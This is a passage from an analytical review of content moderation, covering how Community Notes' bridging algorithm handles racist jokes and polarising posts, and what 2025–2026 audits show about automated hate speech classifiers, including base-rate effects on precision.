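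Suppose ten equally lenient people rate two notes on a joke about a Chinese restaurant. Eight have a factor of +1 and two have a factor of −1, and the overall mean is 0.5. One note says the joke repeats a racist trope, and only the eight find it helpful. The other says the photograph is fake, and everyone finds it helpful.

| Note | Rating by the eight | Rating by the two | Note factor | Note intercept | Result |
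|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "This repeats a racist trope" | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | Needs more ratings |
| "This photograph is a fake" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | Published |

For the first note, the formula gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 for the eight raters who approved of it and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 for the other two. Viewpoint explains every rating, so the note gets no credit despite its 80% approval. The penalties would shift these numbers slightly without changing either result. The example assumes that people divide over racism along the same line as over other notes, which seems likely in American politics but may not hold everywhere.

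The original system also ran the calculation twice. After the first run, it dropped raters who had agreed with the provisional results less than 66% of the time, along with some people who had written poor notes. These filters removed about half of all raters and ratings. They were meant to exclude low-quality contributors, but they could also exclude a person who keeps noticing a problem that both large camps miss.

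### Notes on jokes

Matamoros-Fernández and Nadia Jude, who studies responses to misinformation, researched how Community Notes treats humour. *Community Notes and its Narrow Understanding of Disinformation* (Jude and Matamoros-Fernández, 2025) summarises their research, published in the journal *New Media & Society*, for a general audience. They examined the form that volunteers fill in, the volunteers' work and the notes that X displayed, and closely read public notes whose writers had classified the post as satire. They chose humour because people can use a false story to criticise the powerful or to demean a minority in a deniable way.

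The form first asks whether a post is misleading. Volunteers can then choose reasons, such as a factual error or a joke that people might take as fact. They could also record whether many people would believe the post and whether it posed "considerable harm" or "little harm", until X removed these optional fields in 2024. Even volunteers who filled in the harm field did not discuss the harm in their notes.

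Jude and Matamoros-Fernández found that volunteers fell back on asking whether a post was true or fake. Some of the satire made a political point about people in power, and some relied on racist or sexist stereotypes, but the notes corrected both in the same way. Volunteers also corrected posts that could hardly hurt anyone. One edited screenshot claimed that Elon Musk had changed the colour of the like button, a running internet joke. It attracted four notes, one of which went public. The researchers suspect that such posts get notes easily because everyone can agree they are fake and nobody has a political reason to object. The scoring formula would produce this result.

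The formula also complicates their criticism of the volunteers, because the notes they read closely had already passed it. In the restaurant example, someone who read only published notes would see the one about the photograph and might conclude that volunteers never think about racism. Comparing published notes with rejected ones would show how much of the failure to mention harm comes from the volunteers and how much from the formula.

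Their main conclusion, that correcting false claims does not address harm, does not depend on settling this. The TikTok users who played "it's corona time" over footage of Asian strangers made no factual claim, so there was nothing to correct. When a racist joke does contain a false claim, correcting it can leave the stereotype in place.

They are less convincing when they predict that Meta's notes will extend the "ideological leaning of its CEO" and favour the political right. In Twitter's own 2022 survey, nearly 80% of Democrats found the selected notes helpful, compared with about half of Republicans. The survey can't refute the prediction because it predates Musk's takeover and Meta's version. But the scoring formula has no built-in preference for either party.

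### Whether harm is a fair test

Defenders of notes can reply that notes are meant to correct misleading posts, and that other rules should deal with hate speech. Wojcik and colleagues wanted notes to inform readers and to be found helpful by a broad range of people. In Asterisk's *The Making of Community Notes*, one of the designers also recalls hoping to appear useful across the political spectrum. A platform can use notes and still remove racist abuse. Meta could have introduced notes and kept its old hate speech rules, so much of what Jude and Matamoros-Fernández fear would come from the rule change rather than from the notes.

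The reply works better for X's original design than for Meta. Meta told the Oversight Board that contributors can add context to any post where it might help, including opinions, which its fact-checkers could not rate. Contributors can also add notes to politicians' posts, which were exempt from fact-checking too. Covert racism consists largely of opinion and insinuation, so notes can in principle address material that fact-checks couldn't, though they may not do so in practice.

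The British fact-checking organisation Full Fact (2025) told the Board that notes need "a clearer philosophy of harm, instead of treating all posts equally". Fact-checkers have an interest in this argument, but Full Fact is right about equal treatment, because Meta orders its queue of proposed notes by how recent they are and how many views the post has, regardless of the type of content. A harm field like the one X deleted could move some posts up the queue without rival camps having to agree that a joke is racist. They would still have to agree on the note before anyone saw it.

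### How well notes correct falsehoods

Notes reduce sharing once people see them. In Twitter's randomised test, users who saw a note were 25–34% less likely to like or retweet the post than users who didn't. In the 2022 survey, notes made people about 26% less likely to agree with a misleading tweet. For ethical reasons, though, the survey left out tweets that broke Twitter's rules or might cause harm, so it is weak evidence about racist disinformation. A later review, *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025), also finds a moderate effect on the spread of false posts, partly because some users delete their posts. It cites a study in which medical professionals judged 98% of 205 Covid-19 notes accurate. But a correction can bring the offending account more followers, according to RMIT's *The Repost #05* (2025).

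Most proposed notes are never published, and those that are tend to come late. One study cited in the Board's opinion found that X published 8.3% of the notes proposed between January 2021 and January 2025, after an average delay of 26 hours. Another found that notes appeared an average of 65.7 hours after the post. Meta reported in September 2025 that it was publishing about 6% of proposed notes.

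Notes that go unpublished are disproportionately about divisive subjects. In *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026) analysed all 1.9 million notes on X up to March 2025, with their 135 million ratings, and compared them with data on political positions in 13 countries. The algorithm identified the main political divide in these countries and selected notes with support on both sides of it. As a result, it published too few notes on polarising content, including content about recent elections in the United States, Britain, France and Germany. Wojcik and colleagues had warned in 2022 that, in an extreme case, the system might choose notes well only on trivial topics.

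People may also write worse notes about politics, but that can't fully explain a low publication rate. DiResta's *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* reports that volunteers wrote fifty notes about a plainly false rumour that the candidate Spencer Pratt had received none of 24,000 votes, but none of the notes reached consensus. If raters can't agree on a vote count, they are unlikely to agree that a joke about immigrants is demeaning.

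The British riots of 2024 are closer to Matamoros-Fernández's subject. The Board cites an analysis of five prominent X accounts that pushed false information during the riots. The accounts shared 1,060 posts at the height of the riots, and one received a note. That is a very low rate, even though some of the posts presumably needed no correction.

### Notes outside the United States

The Board neither endorsed nor opposed expanding notes. It advised Meta to leave out countries with repressive governments, active conflicts or a history of large disinformation networks, at least at first, and to be extremely careful where a single political divide doesn't explain the violence.

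The Oversight Board's most important warning for Matamoros-Fernández's argument concerns minorities that several larger groups dislike. The algorithm rewards agreement between people who usually disagree, even when that agreement comes from a shared prejudice. If both main camps in a country look down on the same minority, a note that insults its members could earn a high score, especially if few of them rate notes. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's finding that the algorithm captures the main divide in 13 countries doesn't remove this risk, because the minority may be on neither side of that divide. The risk is so far theoretical. The Board cites no published note of this kind, and it had to reason mostly from research on X because Meta gave it only some confidential figures.

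Language is a more immediate obstacle. Bassett (2025) reports in *How X's Community Notes Leave South Asians Disproportionately Exposed to Misinformation* that only 1,608 of the 1.85 million public notes in an archive are in Hindi, Urdu, Bengali, Tamil, Nepali and other South Asian languages. That is fewer than one in a thousand, for a region with well over a billion people. With so few people using Community Notes in these languages, the system can make little use of local knowledge.

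In September 2026 Meta began testing notes in sixteen Latin American countries. It did not show the notes to the public, and it kept fact-checking in place. The Oversight Board (2026) responded that some of these countries had the risk factors it had listed. The Board was still waiting for Meta's criteria for moving from testing to a full launch, and it urged the company not to treat notes as a replacement for fact-checking.

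Meta said that its American programme had produced more than 50,000 notes in a year and a half. Mündges (2026) points out in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* that fact-checking labels covered over 49 million pieces of content in the European Union in 2025. The comparison exaggerates the difference in human effort, since Meta's software copied each label to matching posts, while every copy of a post needs its own note. The difference in coverage is still real for users who see the copies. On Instagram, notes covered 3% of the false posts that one fact-checking site had debunked, according to Mantzarlis (2026) in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*.

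### Experts, AI and people who know the place

Jude and Matamoros-Fernández would prefer "culturally informed content moderation" by a mix of experts, AI and crowd workers "situated in place and time". They don't explain who would do what, or who would decide when the experts and the crowd disagree. They mention Wikipedia as a crowd-sourced project that works well when its governance is transparent and its volunteers feel the guidelines are their own.

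Parts of this mix already exist. Borenstein, Warren and colleagues found in *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) that notes cite fact-checkers up to five times more often than earlier research had reported, so contributors already depend on experts. A network of European fact-checkers proposed to the Board that platforms approve its members' notes automatically or give their votes more weight. Eight AI contributors wrote half of the notes visible on X in the first three weeks of May 2026, according to figures that Mündges quotes. The Board worries that such tools could crowd out minority perspectives, and Meta says it has no plans to let AI tools submit notes.

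Matamoros-Fernández and Jude say that fact-checkers are trained to judge which falsehoods matter, but they acknowledge that critics often fault fact-checking in general for neglecting harm. The experts they have in mind would therefore have to include people who know the history of a stereotype as well as people who can check a claim.

For *Community-led moderation in 'the ruins' of Twitter/X*, Kasianenko, Matamoros-Fernández and Boichak (2025) interviewed 24 members of NAFO, an online group that supports Ukraine, and examined tweets and 189 Community Notes that mentioned it. The members knew the ethnic slurs and common themes of Russian propaganda, and searched for them in order to report them. The work wore them down, partly because abusive accounts kept returning within hours. They also used notes to ridicule pro-Russian accounts, and posted mocking memes to provoke opponents into breaking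 X's rules so that they could report them. They understood the context far better than a distant moderator would, but they were on one side of a war. A platform that recruits people for their local knowledge will often recruit participants in the dispute, and a bridging algorithm is designed to stop one side from deciding alone.

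## What tests of automated hate speech detection show, 2025–2026

The mix of experts, AI and crowd workers that Jude and Matamoros-Fernández favour needs software that can pick out the posts that people should review. Matamoros-Fernández has written fairly little about how accurate this software is and does not appear to have tested a hate speech classifier herself, so the evidence on accuracy comes almost entirely from other people. The selected publications on her UCD Centre for Digital Policy profile include no such test; the nearest is a 2021 study of YouTube's recommendations. In 2023, she and her colleagues called for audits of platforms' automated systems and doubted that automated removal should be the only or the main answer to harmful content. Their paper cites three works in support of the audits, one of which, by Buolamwini and Gebru, is about software that analyses faces.

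### Drag queens and the "worst of the worst"

The most relevant work she cites is about Perspective, a tool from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. It scores text for toxicity, roughly how likely the text is to drive people out of a conversation. *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?* (Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes, 2021) tested it on tweets by prominent American drag queens. A significant number of the drag queens' accounts scored as more toxic than those of white nationalists. LGBTQ people often trade mock insults, partly to cope with hostility from outside, and Perspective scored these insults as if the speakers meant them.

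The result fits her argument about positionality well, since a word that is an attack from a stranger can be a joke from a friend. But part of the problem was the choice to measure rudeness rather than hate. Many of the tweets presumably were rude, and a white nationalist can state his views politely, so even a perfect detector of rudeness would be bad at detecting hate.

Facebook's software had a different bias, largely because of the company's rules. The rules treated "White people are stupid" the same as an antisemitic or racist slur, according to internal documents obtained by Dwoskin, Tiku and Kelly (2020) for *Facebook will start policing anti-Black hate speech more aggressively than anti-White comments*. At the height of the George Floyd protests, the three derogatory terms that Facebook's systems removed most were "white trash", a gay slur and "cracker".

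That autumn Facebook's engineers began to change this under a project called WoW, for "worst of the worst". They scored types of attack by perceived harm, so that "Gay people are disgusting" ranked above "Men are pigs" for automatic deletion. Contempt for white people, men and Americans still broke the rules, and users could still report it, but the software stopped deleting it automatically. As a result, Facebook deleted about 10,000 fewer posts a day.

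Matamoros-Fernández and colleagues cite the project as an example of a platform taking power relations into account, and complain that outsiders can rarely audit such efforts. Both points are fair, but the reported weights depended only on the target of an attack and not on the speaker, so the project applied only half of what they mean by positionality. Facebook also still classed the posts it stopped deleting as hate speech, so the drop in deletions does not measure corrected mistakes.

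Some of Facebook's researchers proposed going further by retuning the system to delete attacks on Black, Jewish, LGBTQ, Muslim and mixed-race people. In 2019 they had asked thousands of users to rank abusive posts, and even white conservatives rated those aimed at minorities as the most harmful, according to Axios' *Facebook sidelined hate speech study* (2021). Managers rejected the full plan, partly because they did not want to protect some vulnerable groups over others. A spokesman said that the company had adopted parts of the plan, and that adopting all of it would have reduced automated removals of hate speech. The dispute was about whom the rules should protect, so better software could not have settled it.

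### How to count mistakes

Tests of classifiers mostly report these measures:

- **Precision** is the share of flagged posts that really are harmful.
- **Recall** is the share of harmful posts that the classifier flags. Low recall means under-removal.
- **The false positive rate** is the share of harmless posts that the classifier flags. If the platform deletes whatever the classifier flags, a high rate means over-removal.

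Precision depends heavily on how common harmful posts are, and test collections usually contain a far higher share of them than platforms do. In *Moderating Harm*, Muminovic (2025) gave three language models 5,080 YouTube comments in English, Arabic and Indonesian, of which 1,334 were harmful, and asked for a one-digit verdict on each. The study tested for cyberbullying, which only partly overlaps with hate speech, but the share of harmful posts affects precision in the same way for both.

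Claude 3 Opus had a recall of 0.720 and a false positive rate of 0.022. Suppose that a platform runs it on a million comments and that 1% of them, or 10,000, are harmful. The model flags 7,200 of these and misses 2,800. It also flags 2.2% of the 990,000 harmless comments, which is 21,780. Only a quarter of its flags are correct, although its precision in the benchmark was 92%. The same calculation for all three models gives:

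| Model | Recall | False positive rate | Precision in the benchmark | Correct flags per million | False flags per million | Precision if 1% is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.841 | 0.038 | 89% | 8,410 | 37,620 | 18% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.875 | 0.095 | 77% | 8,750 | 94,050 | 9% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.720 | 0.022 | 92% | 7,200 | 21,780 | 25% |

The assumed 1% may be too high. Facebook said in 2020 that about one in every 1,000 comments people saw was hate speech. At that rate, Claude 3 Opus would wrongly flag about thirty comments for every one it flagged correctly.

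These projections are probably also too pessimistic because Muminovic chose videos on which more than 20% of a trial batch of comments were abusive, and harmless comments in a heated argument are harder to tell from abuse than those under an ordinary video. The projected errors are tolerable if moderators check the flagged comments, since they would read about 29,000 instead of a million. The errors are much more serious if the software deletes posts without review, which Facebook began to allow in mid-2019.

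Facebook reported that its software proactively found 95% of hate speech in late 2020, up from 65% in mid-2019. Like the Spanish government's removal rate, this figure leaves out hate speech that nobody identified, so it doesn't measure recall.

The "correct" answers in a benchmark are also not always certain. Muminovic and a second reviewer initially disagreed about 9% of the comments and settled on final labels through discussion. GPT-4.1's labels differed from the final ones on only 7%, so some of its errors may be judgements that a reasonable person could share. The reviewers also relied on translation tools for some of the Arabic and Indonesian comments, so they may have missed slang themselves.

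### Filters that look for slurs

Most audits have to guess which software the platforms use. An audit of Twitch, the live-streaming site, is more direct, because its AutoMod filter screens real chat messages. Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, set up streams that nobody else could see. One bot posted more than 107,000 comments from four research collections, and two others recorded what AutoMod blocked and what it let through. At the strictest setting, the results were:

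| Collection | Hateful messages blocked | Harmless messages blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Real online comments (SBIC) | 19% | 9% |
| Comments written to fool classifiers (DynaHate) | 41% | 41% |
| Machine-generated implicit hate (ToxiGen) | 7% | 2% |
| Real implicit hate (IHC) | 6% | 3% |
| All four | 22% | 16% |

AutoMod missed 93–94% of implicit hate, which relies on stereotypes or insinuation instead of slurs. Such hate is close to what Matamoros-Fernández calls covert discrimination. On the comments designed to fool classifiers, AutoMod did no better than chance, blocking hateful and harmless messages equally often.

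A follow-up test shows why AutoMod let offensive messages through. When the researchers replaced the names of groups in 110 of these messages with slurs for the same groups, AutoMod blocked all 110. It also ignored the rest of the conversation, blocking the same 35 of 100 hateful messages whether or not the researchers put harmless ones between them.

AutoMod also blocks harmless messages because it relies on particular words. Twitch's guidelines allow people to use sensitive words in an empowering way when the intent is clear. Shukla and colleagues had GPT-4o write harmless sentences, many of them educational or empowering, based on twenty sensitive phrases. AutoMod blocked 89.5% of these sentences at a middle setting and 98.5% at the strictest. Because the test used words likely to trigger the filter, the 16% in the table is a better guide to how often it blocks harmless messages in general.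 People can also evade the filter by changing spelling or punctuation. Some of these changes cut the share of sensitive phrases it caught from 100% to 4%.

Twitch as a whole stops more hateful messages than AutoMod alone. About 22% of the hateful messages about race, ethnicity and religion disappeared before they reached AutoMod, apparently because Twitch bans certain slurs across the site. That ban still doesn't catch covert racism. The audit is good evidence for Matamoros-Fernández's claim that automated systems overlook covert racism, at least on a platform whose filter has to work at the speed of live chat.

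Commercial moderation services have similar weaknesses. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent five million queries to services from OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Jigsaw. The services often treated the name of a group, such as "black", as a sign of hate. All five missed too much implicit hate, especially against LGBTQ people, though OpenAI's and Amazon's did slightly better. The five services also flagged too many replies to hate speech, reclaimed slurs and posts about Black, LGBTQ, Jewish and Muslim people.

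One sentence in the test data ties a person's worth to the amount of melanin in their skin. It contains no slur or name of a race, but almost any reader would recognise it as racist. A detector that misses it has failed to identify the meaning of the text, since recognising the racism requires no information about the author.

Customers of these services often share responsibility for the errors, because many classifiers return a score and the customer picks the cut-off above which a post counts as hateful. A lower cut-off catches more hate but also flags more harmless posts. Hartmann and colleagues ask the companies for better guidance on choosing a cut-off.

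### When the systems disagree

The Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech* describes how Neil Fasching and Yphtach Lelkes compared seven systems with one another. Four were general language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and three were dedicated moderation tools. They generated 1.3 million test sentences by combining "all" or "some", one of 125 groups and a hateful phrase, sometimes adding a call for exclusion or violence. A small share of the sentences were neutral or positive.

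The systems often classified the same sentence differently. They agreed more about race, gender and sexual orientation than about education, class and personal interests. Mistral's moderation tool was the most likely to label a sentence hate speech. Because of these differences, the same post could stay up on one site and come down on another. The differences do not show which system was right. Hate speech rules commonly cover race and leave out education, so some of the disagreement may come from the companies' definitions.

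Systems disagreed, for example, about sentences that call everyone in a group "great people" but name the group with a slur. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's tool treated the slur as harmful despite the praise, while other systems gave more weight to the praise. People also disagree about whether such sentences are harmful, and the answer may depend on whether the speaker belongs to the group.

The University of Queensland's *How AI bias can creep into online content moderation* (2026) reports a related experiment in which researchers gave six language models various political personas and had them judge thousands of hateful texts and memes. Overall accuracy hardly changed, but precision and recall shifted in line with the persona's politics. Two moderators could therefore have the same accuracy score but make different mistakes, which harm different people. A platform that publishes only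 overall accuracy would hide this difference, which supports Matamoros-Fernández's call for audits that examine whom the errors harm.

### Local knowledge

Some Australians use "licorice stick" as a coded racist slur, but elsewhere it usually means a sweet or, among jazz musicians, a clarinet. A filter like AutoMod can only block the phrase, which also removes posts about sweets and clarinets, or allow it, which leaves the slur up.

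"Licorice stick" can mean a clarinet or, in Australian usage, be an insult. A language model can usually tell which is meant from the rest of the sentence, provided that its training text included the Australian usage. But if the phrase is the whole comment under a photograph of an Aboriginal footballer, the software needs both the photograph and the local meaning to recognize the insult. An Australian moderator who could see the photograph would probably recognize it in a moment.

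This kind of knowledge is scarce in the data that researchers use to train and test classifiers, especially outside English. Tlelo-Coyotecatl and Escalante's *MexHat* (2026) addresses this for Mexican Spanish with about 1,000 video clips. They label each clip as harmless, offensive or hateful, and divide the hateful ones into three kinds. The task was hard for the first models they tried. A thousand clips is a small set for training but useful for testing. Most audits use text, and video is closer to the TikTok sketches and WhatsApp memes that Matamoros-Fernández studies.

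### The case for automation

One objection to her scepticism is that AutoMod is far from the best that software can do. Shukla and colleagues gave language models Twitch's guidelines and had them classify the same kind of messages, without training them on examples. The models did much better than AutoMod. AutoMod's shortcomings therefore come partly from Twitch's choice of software, which it presumably made because live chat has to be moderated almost instantly.

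Researchers have also trained classifiers to detect covert racism. *Machines Do See Color* (2024) describes one for tweets about the 2019 protest in Ecuador. People labelled tweets for racist content, including covert racism, and the researchers used the labels to train XLM-RoBERTa, a model that reads a text as a whole instead of word by word. The approach undermines any claim that software can detect only slurs. It also depends on people who can recognise covert racism in Ecuador, so the labellers need the local knowledge that moderators would otherwise need.

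Studies of automated hate speech detection usually use "context" to mean the other words in a post. Matamoros-Fernández uses the term more broadly, to include the history of a stereotype. Language models are trained on enormous amounts of text, including a lot about racist tropes. A current model can probably recognise the "yellow peril" trope in a TikTok sketch more reliably than a moderator who has never heard the term and has a few seconds to decide. Her argument about history is therefore a weaker objection to language models than it was to the word filters and classifiers of 2023.

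Software can also take in the surrounding conversation, the picture and the user's earlier posts, which human moderators don't always see. Dwoskin and colleagues reported that Facebook's reviewers could not see the comments, photos or profile picture that appeared with a post they were judging, because the company withheld them to protect privacy. The audits of Twitch and the commercial services mostly tested messages one at a time, so they don't measure how much a capable model would gain from this context.

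Language models can also follow a written policy. Umansky, Kubli and colleagues, in *Improving Hate Speech Detection with Large Language Models*, had GPT-4o-mini classify comments according to a codebook, a document that defines each category. When a platform changes a rule, it can edit this document rather than collect and label new examples, as it would have to for an older classifier. For instance, after the Oversight Board ruled that an implicit comparison of Serbs to rats broke Facebook's rules, the company could have added "implicit" to the instructions and tested the effect the same day.

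ECNL, a European civil society group, reports in *Algorithmic gatekeepers* that platforms now use language models for tasks ranging from removing content to notifying users, largely without outside scrutiny. Fasching thinks it "highly likely" that Facebook, Instagram and X use or are seriously considering models like those he tested, but the companies do not say which models they use.

### What better models can fix

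The 2025 tests used models that companies have since replaced with much more capable ones. Newer models should be better at reading text, so they should less often miss disguised spellings or implicit hate that is clear from the words themselves, or mistake identity terms for insults. The three models Muminovic tested struggled with sarcasm, coded insults and slang that mixes languages. Newer models may handle these better too, but they may improve less on slang that few people have written down. Even a large improvement would need to be checked against the base rate. If 1% of comments are harmful, a model with a recall of 0.9 must wrongly flag fewer than one in a hundred harmless comments for half of its flags to be correct.

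A stronger model can apply Facebook's old race-blind rule or the WoW weights more accurately, but it can't settle what counts as hateful. People who prefer one standard will see the other's results as errors. The "equal status" test for jokes has the same problem. If moderators disagree about the Serena Williams cartoon, the company has to decide whose judgment the model should copy.

Missing information about the speaker is a separate problem, because people may agree on the rule and still lack the fact that decides the case. To judge a drag queen's mock insult, a moderator needs to know who wrote it, who received it and how the two usually talk. The profile sometimes contains this information, and a model that reads it along with the tweet could avoid Perspective's mistake. But when an anonymous account sends the same words to someone it has never spoken to, a stronger model has no more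 information than a weak one.
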